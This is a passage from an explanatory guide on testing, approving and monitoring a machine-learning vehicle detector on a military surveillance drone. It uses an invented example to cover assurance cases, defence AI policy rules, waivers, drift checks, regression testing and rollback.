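*The unit may use detector 1.0 for daytime searches in clear air, from April to November, on days when it has confirmed that the route is free of snow. If the alarm for unfamiliar images flags several frames in a row, the operator stops relying on the boxes and watches the video.*

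The official has two reasons not to allow a tenth of the ground to be white. The detector found 90 of 100 vehicles at that level of cover, but the interval for that result runs from 83 to 94 per cent, so the test doesn't establish that the detector finds at least 85 per cent. A pilot would also struggle to tell 10 per cent cover from 25.

Narrowing the permission also creates new claims to verify. Someone has to show that the unit can check the route for snow, perhaps from that morning's satellite image, and that the alarm works if snow falls during the flight. The alarm flagged 95 per cent of the snowy images in its tests, though the developers had chosen it for its ability to flag such images. The narrower permission also rules out flights in March, so the commander needs another way to watch the roads until April.

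Restricting when the drone flies can't resolve the objection about netting. A unit can see snow before take-off and stay at home, but it can't choose to fly only on days when the enemy isn't using nets. The official instead has to change what people conclude from the drone's output. Every report from the drone should state that a road without detection boxes may still have vehicles on it, and the commander should not move troops based only on an image without boxes.

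### Do assurance cases invite confirmation?

The main criticism comes from Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method described earlier. She wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to discount the rest. She wanted engineers to spend their effort looking for ways the system could be unsafe.

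A military accident supports her argument. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case had been finished the year before, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that it had missed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. The review also found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined the work. Nimrods had flown for decades, so the people writing the case thought they were documenting something they already knew.

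Defenders of assurance cases reply that the fault lies in how people write them. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask case writers to search actively for defeaters and record each one with the reason for dismissing it. In the invented case, the snow objection is recorded beside the claim it defeats. Without the case, the 46 per cent might have stayed in an appendix to the test report while the official read the 91 per cent in the summary.

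The reply is only partly convincing, because a team can also fill the objections column with weak objections it knows how to answer. An independent tester with time, data and no stake in the fielding date will raise better objections than the developer. A programme manager could also check the reviewers by planting an error, such as putting the uncompressed score back into the table, and seeing whether anyone notices. Neither side has much experimental evidence on whether written cases lead to better decisions than other kinds of review.

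### What the approval rules demand

An assurance case is a way of reasoning, and a programme that uses one must still satisfy the rules that apply to it. Four of the best-known rules differ in legal force and in the evidence they require.

| Rule | What it covers | Is it binding? | Evidence it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons | Yes, inside the department, as policy; the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need | Verification of hardware and software; realistic tests against an enemy who adapts; regression tests after changes; a legal review |
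| UK JSP 936 (2024) | All AI in British defence | Yes, inside the Ministry of Defence, as policy | An assessment of ethical and other risks; named senior people responsible; evidence of safe and reliable performance over the system's life |
| Legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Yes, as treaty law, for states that have joined, including the UK but not the US | A finding on whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances; no set method |
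| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Military AI in general | No; states endorse it voluntarily | Rigorous testing within well-defined uses, throughout the system's life; methods and data that others can audit |

None of the four sets a pass mark, so a programme that complied with all of them would still have to decide whether 85 per cent is enough.

A British version of the invented drone would come under JSP 936 even though it is unarmed. Legal review would matter if someone armed it. A weapon is unlawful if its user can't direct it at a specific military target. Lawyers can't judge that for a learned component from a functional description. They would need to know, for example, how often the detector labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle where both occur. The US has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires a legal review of new weapons,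 and an urgent waiver under the directive doesn't remove that requirement.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in 2023, aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Contrary to common descriptions, it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before that revision. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate for a given weapon. Some systems, such as cyber weapons, are exempt from senior review.

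Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to manage the reviews, but no major new limits. Supporters thought this turned a vague process into one that a programme could follow. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted binding law instead, and urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. It also noted that the directive doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

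Another revision was due in early September, under the 90-day deadline in the June memorandum. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. The definitions determine which weapons need senior review. A programme manager should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 one.

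In April the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revision of its targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision also says that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement and the revision can both be accurate, because the doctrine's chapter concerns the future. The change would still be large for testers. When a person starts every action, that person catches some of the machine's errors before they take effect. If the machine starts the action and a person monitors it, testers have to measure whether people can notice an error and stop it in the time available.

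### The argument over speed

The strongest consideration on the Pentagon's side is that testing takes time, and soldiers may die while a useful system waits for approval. The Department of War also argues that it learns faster from using systems than from preparing to field them. Its January strategy calls for putting AI into operators' hands, gathering their feedback "within days not years", and sending out updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

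Suppose 200 vehicles a month pass under the invented drone's patrols. Analysts watching the video find 60 per cent of them, or 120. With the detector, the unit would find 91 per cent, or 182. If the official held the drone back for six weeks to finish the snow trials, the unit would miss 93 vehicles that it could have found.

In a month with snow on half the ground, the detector would find 92 vehicles. If the analysts trusted its boxes and had stopped watching the whole video, the unit would find 28 fewer vehicles than before it had the detector. So the official should let the drone fly over bare ground now while finishing the snow trials. Waiting for every test to finish or skipping the snow trials would do the unit more harm than good.

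Learning in the field also works better for false detections than for misses. The operator sees every false box and can report it the same evening, but nobody reports a missed truck because nobody knows it was there. Developers who rely on complaints will therefore hear mainly about false boxes and may raise the detector's threshold to get rid of them. That would stop the complaints but make the detector worse, because it would miss more targets. The strategy makes usage and mission impact the main basis for future funding, but usage alone would not reveal this problem, so somebody would have to measure misses deliberately.

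The opposing view is that failures in untested systems waste equipment and trust. Sailors learned something when the Navy's drone boats idled in May 2025, but they might have learned the same from a bench test of the configuration, without a night of towing. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that service members need to understand the limits of these systems because they decide when to use them, and that they learn those limits from testing and training.

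Earlier testing might satisfy both sides. In December 2025 the GAO reported that weapons programmes had named problems discovered during testing as a cause of delay. A fault found in a finished aircraft does delay the programme, but it would usually have been cheaper to fix a year earlier. The GAO compared the department's policies with the methods of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly, use digital models and keep asking users for their views. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. That suggests less disagreement about testing than the speeches do, though the department could agree to a recommendation without acting on it.

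### Waivers and the people left to test

The Barrier Removal Board, the board mentioned earlier that can waive requirements not set by statute, meets monthly. According to Air University, Pete Hegseth said that barriers in testing and other areas are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it can't waive the operational testing that US law requires before a major weapons programme moves to full-rate production. But most of the detailed rules for learned components are department policy, including the operational testing manual's rules on independent test sets and data access. Under the strategy's wording, the board could waive those. A waiver is easy to defend if the requirement duplicates another test. If a waiver removes the only flights over snow, the assurance case should record the gap as an open objection,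 so that the approving official knows what the programme skipped.

If Congress writes a requirement into law, the board cannot override it. Congress has started to legislate on the subject. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many promote adoption, but others require the department to develop standards, and one creates a steering committee of senior officials to work on policy, including evaluation.

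Rules also need people to apply them, and the Pentagon has moved to shrink its independent office for judging whether weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave the office, run by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere. By February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), even though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that oversight. The services that want the weapons may still test the other 95 or so, but those programmes lack a check from outside the service.

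The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) found similar shortages in the office that promotes responsible AI. The department told the GAO it had 378 uses of AI as of February, when the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 posts. Division officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring, Military Times reports. A council meant to share solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of the department's organisations said more collaboration could have helped with problems they had in that period. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

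The survey of 10 projects discussed earlier also asked about the department's six tenets for responsible AI. Most respondents had taken at least initial steps to follow them, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, according to KJZZ. These four had broken no rule, because the tenets come from a memo and, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed, are not a formal instruction. But testers check a system against its requirements, so if the requirements omit monitoring, testers have no requirement to check and the contractor has no duty to provide it.

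The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short to draw a conclusion. The GAO's findings concern staff, meetings and plans. They don't show that any of the 10 projects works badly, or that better-staffed projects reach the field sooner, which the department's responsible AI policy is supposed to achieve.

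### When an approval runs out

An approval rests on evidence about one version of a component in one set of conditions, and both will change. Kapusta and colleagues call for fresh checks at intervals and after particular events, and make any declaration of assurance depend on that continuing work. An approving official can write the events into the permission:

| Change | Invented example | What to test again |
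|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developers add 300 snowy photographs | All the earlier test images, then new flights over snow and over bare ground |
| Sensor | Camera software version 5 replaces version 4 | The same raw frames through both versions, then a short flight |
| Enemy tactic | Trucks begin to move under netting | Flights over netted trucks |
| Place or season | The unit moves to the coast | Images from the new area |
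| Mission | An artillery unit asks for the vehicles' coordinates | False boxes, position errors, and whether weapons rules now apply |
| Time | Six months pass without a known change | A repeat of the original flights |

A new mission is the easiest change to overlook, because the drone, the detector and the roads may all stay the same. For surveillance, 40 false boxes an hour waste battery and patience. If gunners receive the coordinates, a false box could lead them to shell a farmer's hay bales or the farmer. The score that justified surveillance doesn't justify this use, and no change in the detector will alert anyone to the difference. The official should therefore approve a specific use that includes the detector, and a unit that wants another use should request a new approval.

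### Watching for drift

Drift is a gradual change in a system's performance or in the conditions it meets. Kapusta and colleagues list shifting input data, worn sensors and material fatigue among the causes, and they treat a model's continued learning in service as an internal cause. In the invented unit, drift comes from scratched lenses, growing crops and repainted enemy trucks.

The easiest signals to collect come from the drone's own records. If the alarm for unfamiliar images normally flags 5 per cent of frames and this week flags 20 per cent, the ground or the camera has changed. The alarm can also miss changes, as it flagged only 12 per cent of the images with netting. The number of boxes the detector draws per hour is harder to interpret, because a fall could mean that there is less traffic or that the detector is missing more of it.

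To measure recall, the unit has to know where the vehicles were. People could label a random sample of frames, but if only 1 in 100 contains a vehicle, they would have to check about 1,000 to find ten. It's easier for the unit to send its own trucks out under the drone. Suppose it makes 50 such passes a month, in varied places, and investigates if the detector misses 11 or more. If recall is still 89 per cent, the detector's overall score after compression, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 2 per cent of months.

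| True recall | Chance of an investigation that month |
|---|---|
| 89% | 2% |
| 80% | 42% |
| 70% | 92% |

The check will catch a collapse quickly but a slow decline only after several months. More passes would help, as would totaling the misses over a quarter. The unit's own trucks also differ from the enemy's, so a steady score doesn't prove that the detector still finds enemy vehicles.

### An update that fixes 50 images and breaks 30

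Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check whether anything that worked before has stopped working. For example, if the developers retrain the detector, the testers could run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 images.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 890 | 30 | 920 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

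The new version is right on 940 of the 1,000 images, up from 920. It corrects 50 of the old version's errors and makes 30 new ones. The improvement is probably real. If the two versions were equally good and the images independent, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. But the unit's operators have learned to work around the old errors, and they have never met the 30 new ones, which make up half of the new version's errors.

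Someone therefore has to look at the 30. They may turn out to be a scatter of hard images with nothing in common, or the labels may be wrong. Suppose instead that 22 of them show vehicles at dusk:

| | Images | Old version right | Broken | Fixed | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 833 | 8 | 48 | 873 |
| Dusk | 100 | 87 | 22 | 2 | 67 |

The update raises the score from 93 to 97 per cent by day but lowers it from 87 to 67 per cent at dusk. A unit that flies only by day should take the update, but one that patrols at dusk should refuse it, even though the average score rises by 2 points.

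The testers should also check what kind of error each of the 30 is. A new false box on a hay bale wastes a minute of circling, but a newly missed truck may lead to the loss of a convoy. For the worst errors, they can set a rule in advance, for example to reject any update that gets wrong an image of a vehicle on a bridge that the previous version got right, even if the average improves.

The developers will want to see the 30 images so that they can fix the errors, and they should see at least some of the images. The testers then need new dusk images for the independent set. Retraining may cause errors on different images, so the testers have to repeat the comparison for every version, which takes little work once the images and labels are stored.

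### Going back to the old version

Rollback means restoring an earlier version when an update goes wrong. It's only possible if someone kept that version, along with its settings, its compression and the camera software it was tested with. If a unit installed camera software version 5 on the same day as a new detector, restoring only the old detector would create a combination that nobody has tested. The unit would have to restore the old camera software too, or test the combination beforehand.

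The permission to field should name who may order a rollback and what triggers it, such as 11 misses in a month's 50 passes. Otherwise the unit may argue about the evidence for weeks while it keeps flying the same version. The crew should also practise rollbacks, because one that takes ten minutes in a workshop may take a day at a forward base with a poor data link.

Restoring the old version helps only if the update caused the problem. If snow has fallen or the enemy has started using camouflage nets, the old version will miss the vehicles too. The unit then has to stop relying on the detection boxes and have analysts watch the video again. It can do this at short notice only if it has kept enough analysts trained.
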